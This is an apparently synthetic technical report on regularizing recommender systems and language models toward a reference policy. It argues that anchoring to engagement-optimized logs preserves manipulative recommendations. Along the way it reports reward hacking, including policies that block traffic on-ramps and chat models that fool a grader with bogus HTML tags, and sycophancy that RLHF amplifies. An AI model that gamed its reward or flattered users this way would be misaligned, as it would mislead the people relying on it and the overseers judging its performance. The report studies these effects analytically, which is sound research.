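# Regularizing recommender systems toward a policy already optimized for engagement

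## Background: recommenders, reference policies and the argument in outline

A recommender system is software that picks which items to show a user from a catalogue too large to browse. It might choose the next clip on a video app, the order of posts in a feed or the products on a shop's front page. Large platforms train their recommenders on records of what users clicked, watched, liked or bought. Increasingly, they also borrow training methods from language-model developers, who first train a model to imitate recorded data and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model tries outputs, and training makes those with a higher numerical reward more probable. These methods usually include a penalty that keeps the new model close to an older one. For a language model, the older model is mostly an imitation of human writing, but for a recommender it is usually an imitation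 of what earlier recommenders showed, and platforms had tuned those recommenders to raise engagement. If the earlier recommenders manipulated their users, staying close to them may carry the manipulation forward.

### A recommender as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually a probability distribution over the possible actions in each situation. For a recommender, the situation is the user's history and the action is an item or a list of items. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) describe the process as a loop in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The policy takes everything shown and chosen so far and produces a list of items, the user picks one, and the pick joins the history. The user's internal state, which includes their preferences, also changes a little, so the policy affects the person whose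 behavior supplies its next input.

The newest systems resemble language models quite closely. A generative recommender produces the identifier of the next item token by token, as a language model produces text. In the set-up of Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, every item has an identifier of three codes, each drawn from a set of 256, and items with similar content share their first codes. Given a user history $x$, the probability of an item $i$ with codes $c_1, c_2, c_3$ is

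$$\pi(i \mid x) = \pi(c_1 \mid x)\,\pi(c_2 \mid x, c_1)\,\pi(c_3 \mid x, c_1, c_2).$$

Three codes allow almost 17 million combinations, but the largest catalogue in the experiments has 18,357 items, so the software permits only combinations that belong to a real item. Apart from that restriction, a developer can treat the recommender as a language model with very short outputs.

The platform logs what it showed and what the user did next. Engagement refers collectively to the clicks, watch time, likes, comments and return visits in this log. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) defines the logging policy, also called the behavior policy, as the policy that served recommendations to users during the logging period.

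The next model then learns from that log. Developers have little choice about this, since training a recommender from scratch on real users would be expensive and would annoy them. Liang and Vlassis (2022), in *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems*, state that a new policy can only learn from data that a previously deployed policy collected. Those data omit any item the old policy never showed, however much the user would have liked it. *ConAlign* (2026) describes exposure logs as so entangled with the system's own policy that nobody can recover users' true preferences from them alone.

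Training on the log now tends to have two stages. First, the model learns to imitate the log by giving high probability to the items recorded there, which language-model researchers call supervised fine-tuning. Then reinforcement learning or a related method shifts the model toward items with a higher reward. Chen and colleagues call this sequence standard practice for generative recommenders, and they list systems from Taobao, Tmall, JD, Pinterest and Kuaishou that include such a second stage. In *ReAlign* (2026), a typical recent case, the generator first learns to reproduce logged lists of items and is then trained toward lists that score well under a reward model fitted to exposure and engagement signals.

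### What the reward stands in for

A recommender ought to benefit its users in some way, but its logs record engagement rather than benefit. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, remarks that defining a good recommendation is much harder than checking the answer to a mathematics problem. OneRec's reward is a learned score that combines signals such as clicks, likes and watch time.

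A measured quantity of this kind is a proxy reward, and the benefit it stands in for is the true value. A policy trained on the proxy can do well on it and badly on the true value, which researchers call reward hacking. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. A policy trained on this proxy has autonomous cars block the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moves freely and the average speed rises, but the drivers on the ramp wait indefinitely.

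The worry with recommenders is that they may raise engagement by changing the user. Carroll and colleagues point out that standard engagement metrics assign no value, positive or negative, to changes in a user's preferences, so a system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still score well if the person stayed engaged. Some preferences are also easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because the catalogue holds more content for them, and a strong taste for one kind of content may yield more engagement than a mild one. Optimizing a policy for engagement over a long horizon therefore creates an incentive to move users toward preferences that yield more engagement. Below, "manipulative tendency" means a policy's disposition to gain engagement by influencing users in ways they would not endorse.

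### The penalty for leaving the reference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method by which developers train a language model against a reward learned from people's judgments. Its usual objective has two parts. One part is the expected reward, which training tries to raise. The other is a charge for moving away from a fixed older policy, the reference policy. In symbols, with $x$ for the situation and $y$ for the output,

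$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $r$ the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\beta$ a number that sets the price of departure. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

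$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

An invented feed has three kinds of video. The reference policy shows cooking 70% of the time, football 25% and outrage clips 5%. A candidate policy shows them 40%, 20% and 40% of the time. The reward is minutes watched, and the reward model predicts one minute for cooking, one for football and two for outrage. The candidate raises the expected reward from 1.05 to 1.40, a gain of 0.35, and its divergence from the reference is 0.56 nats. At $\beta = 0.5$ the penalty is 0.28, which is less than the gain, so the candidate scores higher than the reference. At $\beta = 1$ the penalty is 0.56, and the reference scores higher than this candidate. The penalty comes from the outrage clips, which the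 reference rarely showed.

In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, implementations estimate the penalty from outputs sampled from the new policy instead of summing over every possible output. At each token, they take the difference between the log-probabilities that the two policies assign to it, so an item with a three-code identifier gives three differences. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind, though the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a healthy training run with $\beta$ set to zero. The lecture also notes that the first RLHF work on language models did not fix $\beta$ but used a controller that raised it when the divergence exceeded a chosen target and lowered it when the divergence fell short.

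The same objective applies to recommenders. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) states it with the base generative recommender as the reference policy and a reward term that favors items of higher business value.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The RLHF penalty uses KL(new policy || reference), called reverse KL. It averages over what the new policy would show, so it is large when the new policy often shows things that the reference almost never would. Forward KL, or KL(reference || new policy), averages over what the reference would show, so it is large when the new policy gives almost no probability to things the reference shows often. In the invented feed, the reverse KL is 0.56 nats and the forward KL is 0.34 nats.

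Forward KL is also what imitation minimizes. Lambert derives this in two lines. If $\pi_\star$ is the distribution that produced the data and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\star\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log \pi_\star(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term does not depend on the model, and the second, with its minus sign, is the ordinary imitation loss. So a developer who combines reinforcement learning with an imitation loss on logged data holds the model near the policy that generated the log, even without an explicit penalty. *A General Offline Reinforcement Learning Framework for Interactive Recommendation* (2023) does this deliberately. Its method needs no estimate of the logging policy, because the logged items are already samples from it. Kuaishou's OneRec likewise replaced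 its KL term with an imitation loss. In this report, "anchoring" means any such method, whether it uses an explicit penalty or an accompanying loss.

The penalty for moving away from the reference policy is needed because a reward model is fitted statistically to a limited set of examples. Its scores are informative near those examples, but far from them they are extrapolations and sometimes much too high. Training that maximizes the score will tend to push the policy toward outputs whose scores are overestimated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty in statistical terms, as keeping the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. Without enough restraint, the results can be bizarre. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and extremely wrong.

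Recommenders have the same problem in a less visible form. When a model estimates how a user would respond to items that the log hardly covers, some estimates are too high, and maximization favors those items. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this overestimation as the core challenge of learning from logs. Holding the new policy close to the behavior policy is a standard remedy.

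All of this assumes that the reference policy is good enough to stay near. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the dilemma for reinforcement learning in general. If neither the reference policy nor the proxy reward is good enough, a strong penalty for moving away from the reference limits how good the result can be, and a weak one lets the policy exploit errors in the reward.

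### The argument

Applied to recommenders, the worry takes the following form.

1. Anchoring keeps a trained policy near its reference policy.
2. A language model's reference did not itself come from optimizing the reward now in use. It comes mostly from imitating human text.
3. A recommender's reference did come from such optimization, because it imitates logs that earlier engagement-optimized systems produced.
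4. That optimization left manipulative tendencies in those systems, and their logs carry them.

Therefore anchoring a recommender preserves manipulative tendencies, and a recommender needs a safer reference.

If the reference policy in the invented feed had already given 40% of its recommendations to outrage clips, a new policy could keep that share without penalty but would be penalized for cutting it to 5%.

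No paper seems to make this whole argument. Its parts come from separate lines of work, whose authors mostly had other purposes.

The idea that the value of regularization depends on the reference policy comes from Laidlaw and colleagues. They first proposed regularizing toward a "safe policy", which performs reasonably, though perhaps far below the best possible, and does not hack its reward. Designers could write such a policy by hand or learn it from human data. In a later version of the work, they use the term "base policy" instead and define reward hacking relative to it. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy typically produces, and hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the base policy is typical human driving, but a recommender trained on logs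 has no obvious equivalent.

The contrast with language models rests on what each reference policy contains. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a language model's reference as encoding fluency, instruction following and a prior over reasonable responses. For recommenders, the plainest account is Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report*. OneRec's pre-training fits the distribution of items that users were shown, and the report states that "the exposed items are obtained from the past traditional recommendation system". *GPR* (2025), which presents a generative model for advertising, similarly says that its training data contain only sequences that the historical policy generated, so likelihood training alone would confine the model to imitating past decisions. Both papers treat this as a limit on performance and propose reinforcement learning to overcome it, but neither discusses manipulation.

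The main source for the claim about manipulation is Carroll and colleagues, who explain why optimizing long-term engagement creates an incentive to shift users' preferences. They wrote in 2022 that the extent of such influence in practice had yet to be measured. They also suggest a different target for regularization, "safe shifts", which are changes in a user's preferences that the designers have some reason to trust, such as those that would occur under a recommender that picked items at random.

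The published work closest to the whole argument concerns popularity. Gao and colleagues found that when offline methods keep a recommender close to its behavior policy, or penalize choices that are rare in the log, items and categories that were already popular crowd out the rest. They also examined logs from a video service with 27,285 users and a music service with 120,322. When users were grouped by activity level, those whose viewing or listening was more repetitive were less likely to return the next day in nearly every group. This second finding is only a correlation, and the logs do not come from an experiment on anchoring. But the first is a documented case of anchoring carrying a measurable defect of the old policy into the new one.

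## What closeness to a reference preserves, and what it does not

The argument's first premise is that anchoring keeps a trained policy near its reference policy. A penalty on distance pushes in that direction, but closeness alone doesn't specify which features of the reference survive training. For the KL penalty, we can identify those features exactly, because the policy that maximizes the penalized objective has a simple formula.

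### The policy that maximizes the objective

Take a single situation and drop $x$ from the notation. The objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

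The last expression is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the quantities $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not sum to one. Let $Z$ be their sum, and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\big[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\big].$$

$Z$ does not depend on the new policy, so $J$ is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the new policy is $\pi^*$. Lambert derives $\pi^*$ by the same steps. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the formula should change how people think about the penalty, because it shows that training pulls the policy toward a definite target that has the reference as a factor. Liang and Vlassis derive the same formula for recommenders, with the logging policy as the reference.

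The formula multiplies each item's probability under the reference by a number that depends only on the item's reward, then rescales. Two items with equal rewards therefore keep the same ratio of probabilities as under the reference. An item with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, whatever its reward.

### Two references under one reward

Now sort the catalogue into manipulative items and the rest, and suppose for the moment that the reward is constant within each group. Let $D$ be the reward of a manipulative item minus the reward of any other item. Let $m$ be the manipulative share under the reference and $m'$ the share under the new policy. Dividing one group's probability by the other's cancels $Z$ and leaves

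$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\; e^{D/\beta}.$$

The new odds are the old odds times a factor set by the reward. Suppose two platforms train with the same reward and the same $\beta$, but one platform's reference policy shows 5% manipulative items and the other's shows 30%.

| $D/\beta$ | New share, from 5% | New share, from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.3% | 2% |
| −2.1 | 0.6% | 5% |
| −1 | 2% | 14% |
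| 0 | 5% | 30% |
| +1 | 12.5% | 54% |
| +3 | 51% | 90% |

The penalty preserves the manipulative share exactly when the reward is the same for the groups. When manipulative items earn more reward, their share can still multiply, and when they earn less, the penalty slows the decline. In every row, the second platform's odds are 8.1 times the first platform's, because the new policies keep the full ratio between their references whatever the reward.

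Anchoring can limit manipulation or preserve it, depending on the reward and on what the anchor is compared with. If the reward is engagement and manipulative items are more engaging, $D$ is positive and the new policy is more manipulative than its reference. A larger $\beta$ would reduce this increase, and removing the anchor would make it worse. If the platform has corrected its reward so that manipulative items now score lower, the anchor does harm by holding back the correction. Anchoring to this reference is also worse than anchoring to a cleaner one, which would have given a lower share of manipulative items under any reward.

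A tilt of −2.1 reverses the tilt of +2.1 that raises a 5% share to 30%. If earlier engagement training raised the reference's share from 5% to 30%, the new reward has to disfavor manipulation, relative to $\beta$, as strongly as the old reward favored it just to return the share to 5%. Training a second time with the old reward would raise the share from 30% to 78%.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same three cases in a model of how language-model training progresses with an unreliable grader. With a KL penalty, the policy's probability of giving wrong answers settles at the reference's level if the grader performs at chance, below it if the grader is better than chance, and above it if the grader is worse. The paper's experiment had no penalty, so it isolates the effect of the reward. A small model that solved about 13% of coding problems reached 20.8% with a perfect grader and 13.4% with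 a chance-level one, but fell to 0.16% with a grader slightly worse than chance. The paper recommends KL penalties for stability but warns that they cannot replace a good signal.

Real rewards vary within each group, so the formula uses the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ in each group under the reference, which gives great weight to the highest rewards. Suppose that a tenth of the manipulative recommendations have an advantage of $3\beta$ and the others have none. The mean advantage is only $0.3\beta$, which would raise a 30% manipulative share to 37% if all of them had it. Instead, the share rises to 55%, and the most engaging recommendations grow from a tenth to 69% of the manipulative ones.

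The odds formula also applies to each user separately, since the policy conditions on the user's history. A tilt of −2.1 reduces the manipulative share of a user's feed from 30% to 5%, but if the share was 90%, the same tilt only reduces it to 52%. The users whom the old system served worst therefore remain the worst served, even when the reward correctly penalizes manipulation.

### The price of removing and of adding

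The penalty also has a price in nats, which matters to developers who hold the divergence to a target. If a policy changes only the manipulative share, from $m$ to $m'$, and leaves proportions within each group alone, its reverse KL from the reference is

$$m'\log\frac{m'}{m} + (1-m')\log\frac{1-m'}{1-m}.$$

When $m' = 0$, the minimum distance from the reference is $-\log(1-m)$. Removing a 30% share requires moving $-\log 0.7$, or 0.36 nats, and removing a 5% share requires 0.05. Dymetman proves more generally that, among all policies that never produce unwanted outputs, the closest to the reference is the reference with those outputs deleted and the remaining probabilities scaled up, which he calls the filtered model. Its distance from the reference is minus the logarithm of the probability left after the deletion, before rescaling. Even if 90% of the reference's outputs were manipulative,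 a policy with none would be only about 2.3 nats away.

Raising a kind of content from 0.1% to 30% of recommendations incurs a penalty of 1.46 nats, about four times the penalty for removing content with a 30% share. If the reference never shows the content at all, the penalty is infinite. Suppose that the old system had almost stopped recommending long documentaries because outrage clips kept people on the app longer. The penalty for dropping the clips is small, but the penalty for bringing back the documentaries is large, so most of the freed probability goes to whatever else the old system often showed.

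When a reference policy almost always does one thing, nearly every alternative is very far from it as measured by KL divergence. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment with a behavior policy whose average action achieved 60% of the best possible performance. The experiment kept that average fixed and reduced the variation around it. As the variation approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and learning became unstable or stalled.

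A policy can remove bad content with only a small divergence from the reference, but this does not make anchoring harmless, because the reward must still favor removal. A limit on divergence does not determine whether the manipulative share rises or falls. If that share starts at 30%, a limit of 0.2 nats is loose enough to let it fall to 5% or rise to 61%. A developer who reports only that the new policy stayed within 0.2 nats of the old one has not shown which of these happened, and the figure is even less reassuring where errors in the reward are heavy-tailed.

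Regularization also never completely removes manipulative items that the reference recommends. The total penalty for removing their share is finite, but the penalty per unit removed rises without limit as the share approaches zero. To cut the share from 30% to 1%, the disadvantage of manipulative items must be 3.7 times $\beta$, and to cut it to 0.1%, 6.1 times $\beta$. Each further tenfold cut adds roughly 2.3 times $\beta$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives some probability to every output that the reference could produce. This is useful in that paper's setting because it stops a model from collapsing onto a single answer. In a recommender with a manipulative reference, it means that some probability of manipulative recommendations always remains, although a platform can block particular items outright.

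These results concern the ideal policy, which a real model may be unable to represent. Dymetman gives a toy example with sequences of three tokens, in which a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token based only on the one before, so it cannot learn the rule properly. Nine sequences are valid. At $\beta = 0.2$ the trained model puts 97% of its probability on three of them, although the other six have about 49% of the probability in the filtered model. At $\beta = 0.1$ the trained model puts 97% on a single sequence. Whether large recommenders fail this way has to be tested, but the example is a reason to doubt that strong pressure against manipulative items would leave the rest of the feed unchanged.

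### When the anchor is an imitation loss

Many systems anchor by continuing to imitate the log, as Kuaishou's OneRec does, and imitation minimizes forward KL. Reversing the order of the two distributions also reverses the prices. With $m$ and $m'$ as before, the forward KL is

$$m\log\frac{m}{m'} + (1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{1-m'}.$$

As $m'$ goes to zero, the first term grows without limit, so the penalty for removing a 30% share completely is now infinite. The penalty for cutting a share from 30% to 0.1% is 1.46 nats, the same as reverse KL gave for raising one from 0.1% to 30%.

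The best policy changes too. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives it, in the notation used here, as

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\tilde Z - r(y)},$$

where $\tilde Z$ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward now sits in a denominator instead of an exponent, so a low reward shrinks an item's probability far more slowly. For two groups of items, the condition for the optimum reduces to

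$$\frac{D}{\beta} = \frac{1-m}{1-m'} - \frac{m}{m'}.$$

The table compares how large the disadvantage of manipulative items must be, as a multiple of $\beta$, to bring their share down from 30%.

| Target share | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 3.7 | 29 |
| 0.1% | 6.1 | 299 |

Comparing reverse and forward KL at the same $\beta$ is reasonable because they nearly coincide for small changes from the reference. At $D/\beta = -1$ the resulting shares are still similar, 14% under reverse KL and 16% under forward KL. The results differ more when a developer wants to remove something almost entirely, because an imitation loss (forward KL) penalizes a modest reduction lightly but elimination very heavily.

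An imitation loss, which is a forward KL penalty, strongly protects old behavior but does little to keep out new kinds of manipulation. Suppose a manipulative format has a 0.1% share under the reference and an advantage of $2\beta$. Its share rises to 0.7% with a reverse KL penalty and to about 50% with a forward KL penalty, because forward KL barely penalizes a policy for what it adds. If engagement is the reward and the log is already manipulative, an imitation loss preserves the old manipulative content and lets in more.

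Language-model researchers have noticed the same property and disagree about whether it is useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports better results with forward KL. Its reference was a rough heuristic not meant to be copied strictly, and forward KL let the model explore beyond it. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL did better on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model's outputs more varied than was useful. Neither paper tested a reference with content that the developers wanted to remove, the case where the two directions of KL differ most.

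A developer may also have a forward KL penalty without knowing it. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, uses an estimate of reverse KL as its penalty. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the estimate is correct on average, but its gradient is that of forward KL, KL(reference || new policy). Training follows the gradient, so the policy ends up where a forward KL penalty would put it. Vojnovic and Yun could not tell whether GRPO's designers intended this, but they show that reweighting the penalty term restores the reverse direction.

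The results above, which show that imitation holds content in place, concern a plain imitation loss added to a separate reward term. The loss that Liang and Vlassis derive resembles imitation because it raises the probability of logged items, but it weights each item by $e^{r/\beta}$ after subtracting a baseline from the reward. Its target is the exponential formula, so a sufficiently low reward can quickly reduce a logged item's share.

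The other qualification is that whether imitation preserves the old policy depends on what the model imitates. Lambert describes experiments in which language models that learned a new task by imitation forgot more of their old abilities than models that learned it by reinforcement learning. The models in those experiments imitated data for the new task, whereas a recommender imitates its predecessor's log.

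### How strong the anchor is

Everything so far depends on the ratio $D/\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ has no meaning on its own. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$. Dymetman adds that the effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the reference. He considers a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones, with a target of 90% valid. The right $\beta$ is 0.23 if the reference produces 10% valid outputs and 0.45 if it produces 50%, while a reference already at 90% needs no reward. He suggests that developers choose the share they want and calculate $\beta$ from it. With a reward of 0 for manipulative items and 1 for all others, reducing the manipulative share from the reference's 30% to 5% requires a $\beta$ of about 0.48. The calculation needs an estimate of the manipulative share under the old policy, so the platform must be able to recognize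 manipulation.

In language-model training, $\beta$ is often so small that the reference has little influence on the policy training would converge to. Vojnovic and Yun show that when GRPO chooses between two possible answers, using large groups, the answer with the higher reward ends with a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, whatever the reference. This is 99.8% when $\beta$ is 0.04, the default they cite from Hugging Face's training library. Even a tiny difference in reward is enough, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. With either reference in the example, manipulative items would therefore end below 0.2% if they were the lower-scoring answer and above 99.8% if they were the higher-scoring one.

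Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove more generally that, for any fixed KL penalty, a large enough gap between the best and second-best rewards, relative to $\beta$, puts nearly all of the probability on a single strategy. In the running example, manipulative items reach 99% once their advantage is 5.4 times $\beta$ when starting from the 30% reference, or 7.5 times $\beta$ when starting from the 5% one. A cleaner reference raises the threshold, but a large enough advantage still exceeds it. Consistent with this, language models in their experiments eventually collapsed both with and without a KL penalty.

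These results describe the policy that training would eventually reach, but developers usually stop earlier, which also keeps the policy close to its starting point. Lambert reports a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to find, among the policies that solve a new task, those closest in KL divergence to the starting model. Setting $\beta$ to zero therefore does not remove the starting point's influence. In recommenders, the starting point is usually the same imitation of the log that would have been the reference.

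The reference can also move. In *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), it is a running average of the policy's own parameters, which the algorithm updates every ten steps, with $\beta$ at 0.001. The penalty depends on how far the policy is from that average, so it limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually get from the original model.

A recommender's reference policy can change over time even if nobody designed it to. Liang and Vlassis observe that production systems tend to retrain often on fresh feedback, and they recommend small improvements on each deployed policy partly for that reason. If every round uses the last round's policy as its reference, the factors multiply, and after $n$ rounds the odds have changed by $e^{nD/\beta}$. With an advantage of only $0.2\beta$ per round, ten rounds take the 30% platform to 76% and the 5% platform to 28%. Each round moves the policy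 by at most about 0.005 nats, but after ten rounds the 30% platform is 0.45 nats from where it began. If a platform corrects its reward, ten rounds at $-0.2\beta$ bring 30% down to 5.5%. Over many retrainings, the sign of $D$ therefore matters much more than the strength of the regularization in any one round.

### The reference as a prior

The odds formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by a factor for the strength of the evidence to get the updated odds. The reference policy can be read as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the best policy as the prior updated on that evidence. $\beta$ sets how much evidence a unit of reward counts for.

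Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if a hundred others are nearly as good. The Bayesian reading treats the penalized policy as an update from a prior, which explains why it keeps the others. Researchers disagree about whether closeness to the prior has value in itself. Some think it does, particularly when nobody can write a reward good enough to trust. Others see the penalty as a stopgap and would rather put whatever the prior protects, such as variety, directly into the reward.

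For a recommender the trouble is where the prior came from. A prior should express what one had reason to believe before the evidence arrived. The frequency of an item in an exposure log expresses how highly an earlier policy ranked it, and if that policy was optimized for engagement, the engagement evidence is already in the prior. Suppose that the old policy was itself the product of an update, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \propto \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta_0}$, from some earlier distribution $\pi_0$. Training again on the same reward gives

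$$\pi^* \propto \pi_0\; e^{\,r/\beta_0 + r/\beta}.$$

The same evidence now counts twice, although nobody has learned anything new about which items are good for users. This double counting produces the step from 30% to 78% in the example. Fresh data can improve the estimate of engagement, $r$, but it does not correct for the difference between engagement and benefit.

Vojnovic and Yun also describe the formula as logarithmic opinion pooling, which combines the judgments of several experts by taking a weighted geometric average of their probabilities. Here, the two experts are the reference and the reward. Pooling helps most when the experts have different information, so that each can correct the other. An engagement reward and a log from an engagement-optimized system contain much the same information and are likely to share the same errors.

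A developer who distrusts one reference might use several. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* warns that a single reference biases training toward its "quirks or deficiencies", and derives the best policy under a weighted sum of reverse KL penalties to different references. That policy is the weighted geometric mean of the references, tilted by the reward as before. If the 5% and 30% references have equal weights and don't otherwise differ, the combined reference has a manipulative share of 13%. This is lower than the 17.5% from a plain average, but more than twice the cleaner reference's share.

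## How different the language-model case really is

The argument's second premise is that a language model's reference policy comes mostly from imitating human text, and that nobody optimized it for the reward now in use. This describes the first language models trained with RLHF quite well, but many current ones less well. Even where the premise is true, it establishes only one of the properties a reference policy should have.

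### What the reference contains and protects

In the standard recipe, a developer first trains a model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly web pages, books and computer code. This pretrained model can continue almost any document but doesn't reliably answer questions, so the developer fine-tunes it on prompts paired with good answers. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the fine-tuned model as both the usual starting point and the usual reference for reinforcement learning.

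To build the reward model, the developer samples pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model, asks people which answer they prefer, and fits the reward model to their choices. The fine-tuned model, which serves as the reference, existed before the reward model did, so nobody can have picked it for scoring well. A recommender that imitates its predecessor's log has no such guarantee, because the predecessor may already have been optimized for engagement.

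Staying close to the reference protects fluency, because the reference almost never produces garbled text. It also protects variety, and *Scaling Up RL* credits the penalty with maintaining entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's outputs are. According to the RLHF Book's lecture on regularization, OpenAI also kept its 2022 model, InstructGPT, close to human text by continuing to train it on pretraining text during reinforcement learning, because its scores on standard language tests had dropped.

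An experiment with language models shows how a KL penalty can protect against errors in the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small chat models on school mathematics problems, with another small language model grading the answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters started at 37.5% correct. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and fell to 1.9% without one. Unpenalized models had learned to fool the grader with surplus brackets and made-up HTML tags. When a simple rule checked the final answer instead, the penalty made almost no difference (72.4% with it, 72.9% without). The size of the effect is uncertain, since a smaller model, trained three times per condition, gained only from 20.7% to 24.2% under the language-model grader.

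The reference in that experiment was an off-the-shelf chat model, whose output is far from raw human text. Regularizing toward it still helped, because nobody had trained it on that grader's scores.

### Independence from the proxy

The important property here is that the reference was not selected for scoring well on the proxy reward now being maximized. The proxy reward is the true value plus an error, $r = v + e$, and selection on $r$ favors outputs with a high $v$ or a high $e$ without distinguishing between them. There is no particular reason to expect a reference that was not selected on $r$ to favor outputs with a high $e$. If training finds such an output, the regularization penalizes it for its low probability under the reference. A reference already selected on $r$ gives these outputs extra probability, so the penalty is weakest where the reward most overstates the true value.

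An independent reference can still agree with the reward, because people who write demonstrations mostly write correct answers and a decent reward model scores those highly. The agreement is dangerous when the reference and the reward share errors. A reference can also be independent of one reward but not another, or only partly independent, if the earlier selection was weak or used a related reward.

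Independence from the reward is easy to confuse with neutrality, which means that the reference favors no side or kind of content, and with safety, which means that a policy close to the reference would not harm users. Suppose a developer takes a model that imitates wartime propaganda and trains it to solve equations, using the original model as the reference. The reference is independent of the new reward because the propaganda was not selected for mathematical content, but it is neither neutral nor safe. A feed that gives two political parties equal space, and fills each half with that party's most-clicked posts, is neutral between the parties but not independent of clicks. A children's video service that orders clips by watch time is not independent of watch time, but it may be quite safe if editors approved every clip.

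Premise 2 is only a claim of independence. The objections to it are either that the independence exists but doesn't make the reference safe, or that it doesn't exist.

### What human text contains

Human text includes advertising, propaganda, flattery and fraud, and a model that imitates it can produce all of them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study how training affects sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. A model of human writing sometimes does this already, and in their analysis training increases it when the reward favors it, just as the manipulative share of a feed rises when the reward favors manipulation.

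They also measured how often reward models favor sycophancy. For factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, agreement had the higher average score. When they sampled several answers from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and kept the highest-scoring one, larger samples made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. They deliberately generated the agreeing responses, so the 30–40% describes how the reward models score agreement, not how often a chat model would agree unprompted.

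A KL penalty does little to prevent this, because sycophancy is close to ordinary writing. Suppose the reference agrees with a false belief in 30% of its answers. A policy that always agrees, and otherwise writes exactly as the reference does, is only 1.2 nats away. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model against a learned reward and used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment. In the first round of training, quality collapsed only beyond about 200 nats. A KL limit can therefore keep out text that no person would write and still leave plenty of room for flattery and other manipulation that people commonly practice.

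Much web text was written to win clicks, which raises a different sort of objection, about whether the text is independent of the proxy. Publishers learned from click counts which headlines worked, and ranking systems influenced which pages people read, copied and imitated. If the tricks that win clicks also work on human raters, the text has already been selected on a signal related to the proxy.

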